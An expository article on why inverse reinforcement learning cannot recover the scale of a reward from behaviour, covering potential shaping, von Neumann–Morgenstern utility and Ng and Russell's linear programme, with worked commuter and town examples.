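# Non-identifiability of reward scale in inverse reinforcement learning

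## Background: recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its actions. Researchers usually write the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Behaviour does not uniquely determine these numbers. A commuter who minimises minutes of travel takes the same trains as one who minimises seconds, although the numbers in the second reward are sixty times as large, so no record of journeys could show which reward is correct. This freedom to multiply a reward by a positive number is called the non-identifiability of reward scale. It often does no harm for a single agent, but it matters when someone wants to use the numbers to measure the strength of a preference or to compare one person's reward with another's.

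### The Markov decision process

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent who acts step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. For example, a commuter at their home station can take a direct train that reaches the office in 40 minutes, or a route with two 15-minute legs and a change between them. On one day in five, the commuter misses the connection, and the rest of the journey takes 45 minutes instead of 15.

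The states are the commuter's possible situations: at home, at the interchange in time, at the interchange too late, and at the office. In each state the commuter chooses an action, such as boarding the direct train. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. For example, boarding the connecting train gets the commuter to the interchange in time with probability 0.8 and too late with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each step from state s to state s' by action a. Here that number is minus the minutes the step takes, and zero for every step after arrival.

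The return of a whole course of events is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under π, and its Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. Q(s, a) is therefore the expected value of R(s, a, s') + γV(s'), and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over actions, weighted by their probabilities under π.

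With γ = 0.9, the direct train has a Q-value of −40. The connecting route has a Q-value of −15 + 0.9 × (0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × (−45)) = −33.9, so it is the better choice, and −33.9 is the optimal value of the home station. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. When actions tie, several policies can be optimal, but they all have the same V and Q.

### The inverse problem

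Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward from the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998, and Cao and colleagues credit him with observing that it is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward.

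Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to learn skills from demonstrations and to find out which reward a natural system optimises. They identified degeneracy as the main obstacle, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. A reward of zero everywhere is always in that set, because it makes every action equally good. To choose from the set, they proposed a heuristic that picks the reward that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives. Doubling a reward doubles this separation, so the heuristic has a solution only if the size of the rewards is capped, and the cap then determines the scale.

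A copy of the policy is enough to reproduce the behaviour under the same conditions. But suppose engineering works raise the chance of a missed connection from one in five to one in two. The connecting route now has a value of −42, while the direct train still has a value of −40. Someone who knows the reward can predict that the commuter will switch to the direct train, but someone who has only copied the old policy will wrongly predict the connecting route. Cao and colleagues connect this with the Lucas critique in economics, the argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a pattern fitted to past decisions is a poor guide to the effects of a new regulation.

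Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar point about driving. Repeating an expert's path down a motorway fails because the traffic is different each time, so they treated the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their algorithm, however, does not need to recover that reward. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a collision or the choice of the middle lane, and searched for a policy with nearly the same expected discounted total of each feature as the expert's. Such a policy performs within a small margin ε of the expert under the expert's unknown reward. To keep rewards bounded, Abbeel and Ng required the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. The units of ε depend on this convention, which the demonstrations cannot test.

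Helping a person requires a more accurate model of their preferences than imitating them does. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that an imitator can use false inferred preferences if they improve the imitation, whereas a method meant to understand someone's motives has to capture their true preferences as faithfully as possible. An assistant needs those true preferences to plan a journey its user has never made.

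### What "identified up to" means

An IRL method infers the reward from behaviour, using an assumption about how the reward gives rise to that behaviour. Skalse calls this assumption the behavioural model. In one such model, the agent always acts optimally. In another, Boltzmann rationality, the agent can make mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are less likely.

If the agent keeps returning to a state, the share of visits on which it takes a given action converges to the policy's probability for that action. Cao and colleagues use this to split the problem into estimating the policy from the record and inferring the reward from the policy. More data reduces the statistical error in the first part but doesn't help with the second.

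*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines the second part exactly. It treats a data source as a function f of the reward, where f(R) is what an observer with unlimited data would learn if R were the true reward, such as an optimal policy, a noisy policy or a ranking of journeys. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce the same data and belong to the same class. A sensible learning method finds a reward in the same class as the true one, but which reward it finds depends on the method and its starting assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the failure to identify the true reward to the model rather than to any particular estimator, since the data have the same distribution under either reward.

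A data source identifies a reward R up to a set T of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when some transformation in T turns one into the other. For example, data identify a reward up to positive scaling if multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the data unchanged and any other change to the reward would change the data. Many known results also involve potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps.

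The size of an equivalence class depends partly on which reward functions the analyst allows. Ng and Russell let the reward depend on the state alone, Cao and colleagues on the state and the action, and Skalse and colleagues on the next state as well. Averaging the reward over the next state leaves the values unchanged, but only for one fixed set of transition probabilities.

Ambiguity about the reward does not always matter. Skalse and colleagues describe a use of the reward as a second function g, whose output is what one wants to compute. The use is safe if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so that every reward in a class leads to the same result. The commuter's choice of the connecting route, with a one-in-five risk of missing the change, is compatible with all three rewards in this table. The third gives a penalty of 60 instead of 45 for the rest of the journey after a missed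 connection, as it might for someone who hates waiting on platforms.

| Candidate reward | Direct train | Connecting route, 1 in 5 missed | Connecting route, 1 in 3 missed | Better route at 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the minutes | −40 | −33.9 | −37.5 | Connecting |
| The same, doubled | −80 | −67.8 | −75 | Connecting |
| Extra dislike of waiting | −40 | −36.6 | −42 | Direct |

Any of the three rewards will do for planning a journey under present conditions. If one connection in three fails, the third reward favours a different train from the other two, so the class is unsafe for planning under those conditions. Skalse similarly concludes that, for the standard behavioural models in general, the ambiguity is usually unproblematic but too great to guarantee transfer to new environments. Doubling a reward changes neither decision, but it changes the size of the values, so a use that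 depends on their size is unsafe even when the data determine everything else about the reward.

The definitions also show where the reward's scale is lost. An object computed from another leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the original does. The optimal Q-function doubles when the reward doubles, so it preserves the scale. The optimal policy depends only on which action has the highest Q-value in each state, so one cannot recover the size of the values from the policy alone.

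Many researchers have responded to ambiguity by adding assumptions until a single reward remains. One such assumption sets the largest reward to 1, which selects one member of the class of rewards that fit the behaviour but adds no evidence about the person. Skalse and colleagues instead describe the whole class. Their analysis assumes that the behavioural model is correct, which is never quite true for humans. Skalse finds that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

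### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists met the problem of scale much earlier, in utility theory, where a utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. Such utilities are ordinal, so any transformation that keeps their order represents the preferences equally well.

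Ordinal utilities cannot guide choices under risk, because their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 to an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

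Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got past this by using choices between lotteries to measure utility. Suppose that someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, we can find Bangkok's by varying the odds of a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If they are indifferent at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, because each utility on the second scale is four times its value on the first, plus one.

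Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive. Small enough changes in the odds must not overturn a strict preference, and mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, must not reverse their order. The resulting utility is cardinal, meaning that it is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any two correct scales u and u' satisfy u' = a·u + b with a > 0.

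Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit has the same structure, with F = 1.8 × C + 32. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 is 68. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit, so the ratio depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility likewise supports the claim that one improvement is twice as large as another for the same person. It has no natural unit and no natural zero, so it cannot classify an outcome as good or bad in itself.

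In a Markov decision process, the return replaces utility, and each action amounts to a lottery over courses of events. Multiplying every reward by a multiplies every return by a. Adding a constant k to the reward at every step, forever, adds k/(1 − γ) to every return. An observer of behaviour is usually worse off than von Neumann's questioner, who can offer any lottery. The commuter faces only the risks in the timetable, which is why the table above was still consistent with the commuter hating platforms.

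### Two questions about scale

The missing zero seldom causes trouble, because a constant raises all of a person's options alike. The missing unit raises two separate questions.

One question is what, if anything, fixes the scale of a single person's reward. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people rank the three holidays the same way and accept the same three-quarters lottery, but Cardiff is a dream come true for one and only the best of a bad lot for the other. If that difference is real, we need evidence other than their preferences between lotteries to detect it.

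The other question is how two people's reward scales relate. Suppose a station manager can hold one train for either of two late commuters, and the inferred loss from missing it is 10 for the first and 12 for the second. If the manager compared these numbers directly, they would hold the train for the second commuter, but halving all of that commuter's rewards would fit the same behaviour equally well, reduce the 12 to 6, and reverse the decision. The manager needs the ratio between the two commuters' units of reward, which neither commuter's choice of route reveals.

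## Scaling and potential shaping

Doubling all of a commuter's rewards doesn't change which trains are best to take. Neither does potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. Shaping matters for questions of scale because it can change how much better one situation appears than another, or even which appears better, and changing the unit of reward can't undo this.

### Rewards that guide learning

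Potential shaping came out of the practice of training agents. An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. These additions can cause unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

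Klassen's simplified version has a row of positions, a reward of −1 per move, a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, and no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can eventually accumulate more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal fixes this, because going forward and back then gives a total of −2, as it did before the bonus.

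The remedy works because the bonus and the charge are both differences in one quantity, the agent's progress. In general, one can choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s' the term

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The word "potential" comes from physics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare shaping to a force field in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

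### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a term of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved the converse, that any other added term may make the agent choose a suboptimal policy unless there are further assumptions about the environment. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as in utility theory. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already shown in 1975 that shaping preserves the optimal policies, and the converse was new in the 1999 paper.

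The proof that shaping is harmless takes a few lines. Along a course of events s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every state between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the process goes on forever and Φ is bounded, as it must be when there are finitely many states, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. The new return is therefore

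G' = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every available course of events by the same amount. Taking averages gives, for any policy,

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action remains the best. This argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment. Klassen points out that it also holds for every policy, not only optimal ones, so a suboptimal policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount under both rewards.

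Suppose we set the potential to −30 at the interchange when the commuter arrives too late for the connection, and to zero in every other state. The step that ends in a missed connection now has a reward of −15 + 0.9 × (−30) = −42 instead of −15. The rest of the journey has a reward of −45 + 30 = −15, the same as for someone who caught the connection. Shaping has moved the whole penalty for being late to the step where the commuter misses the train. The direct train still has a Q-value of −40 and the connecting route −33.9, and shaping would also leave both Q-values unchanged at any other rate of missed connections.

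### Why only potentials work everywhere

The commuter who hates waiting on platforms is a different case, because their extra penalty of 15 after a missed connection can change which route is better. No potential could produce this penalty, because a potential would add the same total reward to both routes, since both start at home. The penalty adds 0 to the direct train and 0.9 × (−15) = −13.5 to the route with a missed connection.

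Jenner and colleagues give a general proof that follows the same pattern. Let F be a term that we can add to any reward, in any environment, without changing the optimal policies. Every policy is optimal under a reward of zero, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. F therefore cannot depend on the action. If F were larger for one action from s to s' than for another, then in an environment where both actions always lead from s to s', a policy that chose the action with the smaller F would not be optimal.

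Now take two endless paths from the same state, and an environment in which the agent can follow either of them with certainty. Both must be optimal under F, so F has the same return along both. The return of F therefore depends only on the starting state, and we can write it as −Φ(s). A path that begins with a step from s to s' has the return

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'),

and rearranging gives F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

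This proof uses a different environment for each added term that is not potential shaping, which is why the theorem concerns all environments at once. Ng and colleagues assumed that the analyst knows nothing about the transitions, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential shaping is still the only addition certain to be safe under a weaker assumption. They required only that wherever the agent might move from one state to either of two others, different actions could lead to each. For example, an analyst might know that a robot on a grid cannot jump between distant squares, and be unsure only about where the walls are.

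By the theorem, potential shaping terms are the only terms that are safe to add to every reward. Doubling a reward R is consistent with this, even though it adds R to itself and R is not usually a shaping term. Adding the same R to −½R gives ½R, which reverses all the agent's preferences, so R is not safe to add to every reward. Scaling is harmless only because the term it adds depends on the starting reward, so it must be listed separately from shaping as a harmless change.

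An optimal policy in a single environment is compatible with many rewards that differ by more than scaling and shaping. Knowing how the agent would rank all policies in that environment, including the bad ones, narrows down the reward much further. Skalse proves that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and changes that keep the expected reward of each action the same. A change of this last kind can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another, so that the two changes cancel when weighted by the states' probabilities. A full ranking in one environment therefore narrows down the reward almost as much as optimal policies in all environments do in Ng and colleagues' theorem.

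### Adding a constant to every reward

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to scaling and an added constant, so one might expect the list of harmless changes to include a constant too. If the process never ends, the list already covers it. Give every state the potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ). Then

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c,

so adding c to every reward is a special case of shaping. More generally, suppose we multiply a reward by a, add c and then shape it with a potential Φ. We get the same result by multiplying it by a and shaping it with the potential Φ − c/(1 − γ). "Affine plus shaping" and "scaling plus shaping" therefore describe the same set of rewards. With γ = 0.9, adding 5 to each of the commuter's rewards, including the zeros after arrival, raises every return by 50 and changes no decision.

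This fails when an episode can end early and the constant stops with it. Suppose we add −10 to each step of the commuter's journey but nothing after arrival. The direct train takes one step, so its value falls from −40 to −50. The connecting route takes two steps, with the second −10 discounted, so its value falls from −33.9 to −52.9, and the direct train becomes the better choice.

Over n steps, the constant adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return, which depends on n. The last term of the telescoping sum, γⁿΦ(sₙ), need not be zero after finitely many steps. Skalse and colleagues remove this term by requiring the potential to be zero at terminal states, where the process has stopped and all further rewards are zero. A constant potential must then be zero everywhere. Without discounting, a constant potential adds no reward, since Φ − Φ = 0.

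If all episodes have the same fixed length, adding a constant to the reward at each step does not change which policies are optimal, because it adds the same amount to every return. It can change them if the agent's choices affect the episode's length, because the reward after the episode ends is still zero. For example, a reward of −1 per step gives the agent a reason to finish, but adding 2 makes the reward +1, which gives the agent a reason to continue.

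### Preferences between lotteries

An interviewer who offered lotteries over complete journeys could learn more about the commuter than from their choice of route alone. With γ = 0.9, the route with a connection has a return of −28.5 if the commuter catches the connection and −55.5 if they miss it, while the direct train has a return of −40. A commuter who cares only about minutes is indifferent between the two routes when the chance of catching the connection is about 57 per cent. For the commuter who hates platforms, missing the connection has a return of −69, so they are indifferent at about 72 per cent. The interviewer can therefore tell the two commuters apart, but doubling all of either commuter's rewards would not change that commuter's answers.

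Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what can be learned about an agent's reward function from unlimited questions about which lotteries over trajectories it prefers. They assume that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected return. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these preferences determine the return G up to a positive affine transformation, G' = aG + b with a > 0. Skalse and colleagues showed that the preferences therefore determine the reward function up to positive scaling and potential shaping, where the potential must have the same value in every possible initial state. The rewards for transitions that can never occur also remain undetermined, since no possible trajectory includes them.

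One half of this correspondence follows from the formulas above. Scaling the reward by a multiplies every return by a, and shaping with a potential of −b in the initial states then adds b.

For the other half, Skalse considers two rewards whose returns differ by the same constant b on every path from some starting state. On any path that passes through a state s, the total difference is b whatever happens after s, and the difference up to s depends only on the steps already taken. So the returns from s onward must differ by the same amount on every continuation. If we set the potential of s to minus that amount, comparing the returns before and after a single step shows that shaping turns the first reward into the second. If one return is a multiple of the other, we can first scale the rewards so that the returns agree, then apply the same argument with b = 0.

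If every journey begins at home, every potential meets the condition on the initial states, including the one that assigned −30 to being late at the interchange. Even unlimited questions about journeys from home therefore can't establish how the value of being at the interchange too late for the train compares with the value of being there in time.

### Value losses between states

Suppose someone lives in one of two towns, A and B, and γ is 0.9 per year. Each year's reward is 1 for staying in A, 0.8 for staying in B, 0 for moving from A to B, and −2 for moving from B to A. The best policy is never to move, which gives A a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and B a value of 8. The table compares this reward with a shaped version in which A has a potential of 5 and B a potential of 0.

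| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward for moving from A to B | 0 | −5 |
| Reward for staying in B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward for moving from B to A | −2 | 2.5 |
| Value of being in A | 10 | 5 |
| Value of being in B | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of moving from A instead of staying | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cost of moving from B instead of staying | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a flood destroys town A overnight and the person wakes up in B. Their value falls from 10 to 8 under the original reward but rises from 5 to 8 under the shaped reward. Yet the person would make the same choices under both rewards in any environment.

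If we multiply both rewards by a positive number a, the changes become −2a and 3a, which still have opposite signs. So even if we learned the correct unit, we could not say whether the flood had harmed this person. Shaping adds Φ(A) − Φ(B) to the change in value, so with a suitable potential Φ that change can be any number.

The person could move from A to B at any time, so by staying they are choosing A over moving to B, including the year of the move. Moving is worse by 2.8, but their behaviour does not show how much of that is due to the move and how much to life in B. Staying therefore does not prove that they prefer life in A. Under the shaped reward, B is the better place to be, but the move is so unpleasant that they are better off staying in A.

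An analyst can settle the division by assumption, commonly that rewards depend only on the current state. Staying in A and leaving A must then have the same reward, so shaping must add the same amount to both, which is possible only if the two potentials are equal. Skalse and colleagues observe that restrictions like this reduce the available shaping but don't necessarily eliminate it. Here the restriction would make the difference in reward between the towns meaningful, up to a choice of unit. It would also rule out any special penalty for moving, which is a substantive claim about the person and is false of both rewards in the table.

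Other analysts choose a potential by convention, for instance to measure how far apart two rewards are without counting differences due to shaping. One method that Skalse describes uses the value function of a fixed policy as the potential. If that policy is to stay put, both rewards in the table become the same: 0 for staying in either town, −2.8 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. Both towns then have a value of zero, so the flood causes no loss. Jenner and colleagues instead choose the reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares. If all four steps have equal weight, A has a value of about 9.97 and B about 9.03, so the flood causes a loss of 0.94. Each convention is useful for comparing reward functions, but the size of the loss is determined by the convention, not the person.

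The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. Jenner and colleagues, citing Devlin and Kudenko, explain that if the reward can change from year to year, the potential can too. Comparing the person's value in A this year with their value in A next year then raises the same problem as comparing their values in A and B.

### Differences that survive shaping

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every policy that starts in s. For any two policies π₁ and π₂,

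V'(s; π₁) − V'(s; π₂) = V(s; π₁) − V(s; π₂),

where V(s; π) is the value of following π from s. The last two rows of the table are differences of this kind. For the commuter, taking the direct train instead of the connecting route costs 6.1, whether the penalty for a missed connection falls on the missed train or on the wait that follows.

Scaling still changes the size of these differences, but not their ratios. If we know the reward up to scaling and shaping, we can say that leaving A loses 2.8 times as much value as leaving B. The two differences come from different states, but each is between two policies that start in the same state, so the potential of that state cancels.

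The flood can also have a meaningful loss if we define it in the same way. We compare two courses of events that both start in A, one with the flood and one without it, rather than comparing the value of being in A with the value of being in B. If the year of the flood has the same reward as a year in which the person moves voluntarily, the loss is 2.8 under both rewards. This equality is a further assumption, because a person who never moves by choice may feel quite differently about a forced move. An interviewer could test it by offering lotteries between staying in A and losing one's home there.

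Lotteries over the starting town would provide a direct comparison of A and B. If episodes can begin in either town, and the interviewer can ask which one the person would rather begin in, then the two potentials must be equal, and the difference of 2 between the original values is meaningful up to its unit. But someone who already lives in A never faces that choice, so a record of their moves does not reveal this preference. Anyone who wants to add up the flood's harm to several people has the same problem. Before looking for a common unit, they need to define each person's loss as a difference that shaping leaves unchanged.

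## What optimal behaviour leaves open

Asking an agent unlimited questions about lotteries would reveal its reward up to positive scaling and potential shaping. Most records of behaviour contain much less information, because they come from a single environment and show what the agent chose but not how it would rank the options it turned down. If the agent also always acts optimally, the record does not determine the scale of the reward or much of its shape.

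### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by describing every reward for which an observed policy is optimal. Ng and Russell let the reward depend on the state alone, so with N states it is a list R of N numbers. They assume the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's choice in every state. We can rename the actions so that the agent's choice is a₁ in every state.

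Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities for a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for another action a. An agent that always takes a₁ receives the reward of its current state, followed by the discounted value of the next one. So V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix.

The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain in any state by taking another action once and then going back to a₁. Such a deviation gives R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. As the derivation in Oh's course slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows, R(s) drops out because it is the same for every action. What remains is P₁V ≥ PₐV, and substituting for V gives

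(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so each entry is the expected discounted number of times that an agent starting in one state visits another. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the value of each state. The matrix P₁ − Pₐ gives how much choosing a₁ instead of a changes the probability of each next state. Each row of the full product is therefore the expected next-state value that the agent would lose by choosing a in the corresponding state, and the condition requires every such loss to be at least zero.

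Suppose someone can live in any of three towns, A, B and C, and can move for free at the end of each year. Wherever they start, they move to A and stay there. With γ = 0.9, the inverse matrix contains these discounted numbers of years:

| Starting town | Years in A | Years in B | Years in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 1 |

If the yearly rewards are r_A, r_B and r_C, being in A is worth 10r_A and being in B is worth 9r_A + r_B. Going to B instead of A therefore loses r_A − r_B, and going to C loses r_A − r_C. The two possible deviations in each of the three towns give six inequalities, but these reduce to r_A ≥ r_B and r_A ≥ r_C. From the person's moves, we can infer only that neither B nor C has a higher reward than A.

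### A cone of rewards

Every inequality in Ng and Russell's condition compares a weighted sum of rewards with zero. If a reward function R satisfies them all, so does any positive multiple of R, and if two reward functions satisfy them, so does their sum. These two properties make the set of solutions a convex cone. The positive multiples of each solution form a ray from the zero reward, and the condition does not distinguish between points on that ray.

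The cone contains every constant reward, whether positive, negative or zero, because it makes no difference where an action leads if the reward is the same everywhere. We can therefore add any constant to a solution and get another solution.

Requiring strict inequalities would exclude the constant rewards, because a₁ would then have to be better than every alternative. But an observer who sees only a₁ can't tell whether the agent preferred it or was breaking a tie. Strict inequalities also would not fix the scale, since a positive loss remains positive when we halve it.

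### More freedom than scaling and shaping

A single optimal policy leaves far more ambiguity about the reward than positive affine transformations and potential shaping, which are commonly described as the only ambiguities that remain after observing behaviour.

The simplest counterexample has one state and three actions. A diner eats at the same canteen every day and always orders soup rather than salad or a sandwich. Today's order has no effect on tomorrow's menu, so the diner simply picks the dish with the highest reward. Three candidate rewards, listed in the order soup, salad, sandwich, all fit this record:

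| Candidate reward | Usual order | Order if the soup runs out | Salad, or a coin toss between soup and a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | Soup | Salad | Coin toss |
| (3, 0, 1) | Soup | Sandwich | Coin toss |
| (3, 2.9, 0) | Soup | Salad | Salad |

With only one state, potential shaping adds the same constant to every action's reward, so scaling and shaping can only turn R into aR + c. This preserves the ratio of the loss from taking salad instead of soup to the loss from taking a sandwich instead of soup. That ratio is 2/3 for (3, 1, 0), 3/2 for (3, 0, 1) and 1/30 for (3, 2.9, 0), so scaling and shaping cannot turn any of these rewards into another. The same three lists also fit the person who always moves to town A, if we read them as rewards for living in A, B and C.

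Skalse and colleagues worked out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal actions in a given environment, which they call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R₂ results from such a transformation of R₁ if we can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here E is the average over the possible next states S'.

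This works because every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so Ψ(s) equals the largest value that the left-hand side takes for any action. Only the optimal value function of R₂ has this property, so Ψ is that function. The actions that reach equality are then the optimal actions under R₂, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ serves as Ψ.

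We can turn the inequality into a recipe for building every such reward. Choose any Ψ, choose a loss L(s, a) that is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others, and set the expected reward of action a in state s to

Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')] − L(s, a).

The terms with Ψ are potential shaping with Φ = −Ψ. Apart from shaping, the reward consists of the losses, and we can tell from an optimal policy only which losses are zero. Scaling would multiply all the losses by the same number, but here we can change each nonzero loss separately.

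An observer who sees only optimal behaviour cannot recover even the quantities that scaling and shaping leave unchanged. In the earlier example of two towns with moving costs, leaving A lost 2.8 times as much value as leaving B. A person who never leaves either town would behave identically if that ratio were one thousandth. Likewise, an observer who sees the commuter regularly take the connecting route cannot tell whether the direct train would be worse by 6.1 units of value or by 600, even if the observer knows the value of the best route.

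Skalse and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, the zero reward again fits any record of behaviour. They consider the assumption demanding, but point out that wrongly making it does little harm to someone who only wants a good policy, because the inferred reward will not make a bad action optimal.

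An optimal agent may also never visit some states, so the record has no information about its choices there. If someone always lives in A, life in B could have almost any reward, as long as moving there does not look attractive. A very high reward for life in B would therefore need an equally large penalty for the move.

### Choosing one reward from the cone

Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in full Ng and Russell's heuristic for choosing one of these solutions when the number of states is finite. The heuristic maximises

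Σₛ minₐ (P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where P(s) is the row of the matrix P for state s. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no single reward may exceed R_max in absolute value. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

The first sum is the margin by which a₁ beats the next-best action, added up over all states. The second sum penalises each unit of reward, positive or negative, by λ, which favours solutions that are zero in most states.

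For the person who always moves to A, the programme maximises

3(r_A − max(r_B, r_C)) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B| + |r_C|).

Raising r_A from zero by one unit adds 3 to the margin and costs λ. Lowering r_B and r_C together by one unit also adds 3 but costs 2λ. The answer therefore depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty λ | Rewards for A, B and C | Advantage of A over B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | R_max, −R_max, −R_max | 2R_max |
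| Between 1.5 and 3 | R_max, 0, 0 | R_max |
| Above 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The behaviour is the same in every row, but setting the cap at 100 instead of 1 makes the inferred advantage a hundred times as large, and raising λ from 1 to 2 halves it.

The cap matters this much in every environment, because doubling R doubles both the margin and the penalty. If the margin exceeds the penalty for some reward, scaling that reward up increases the difference, so the programme enlarges the reward until one state reaches the cap. If the margin exceeds the penalty for no reward, the best answer is zero. Fischer describes the threshold of λ at which the answer becomes zero, and suggests setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

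Other penalties can set the scale without a cap. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared rewards, the solution would be 3/(2λ) for A and −3/(4λ) for B and C. Halving λ would double every reward, so the analyst would still set the scale by choosing λ.

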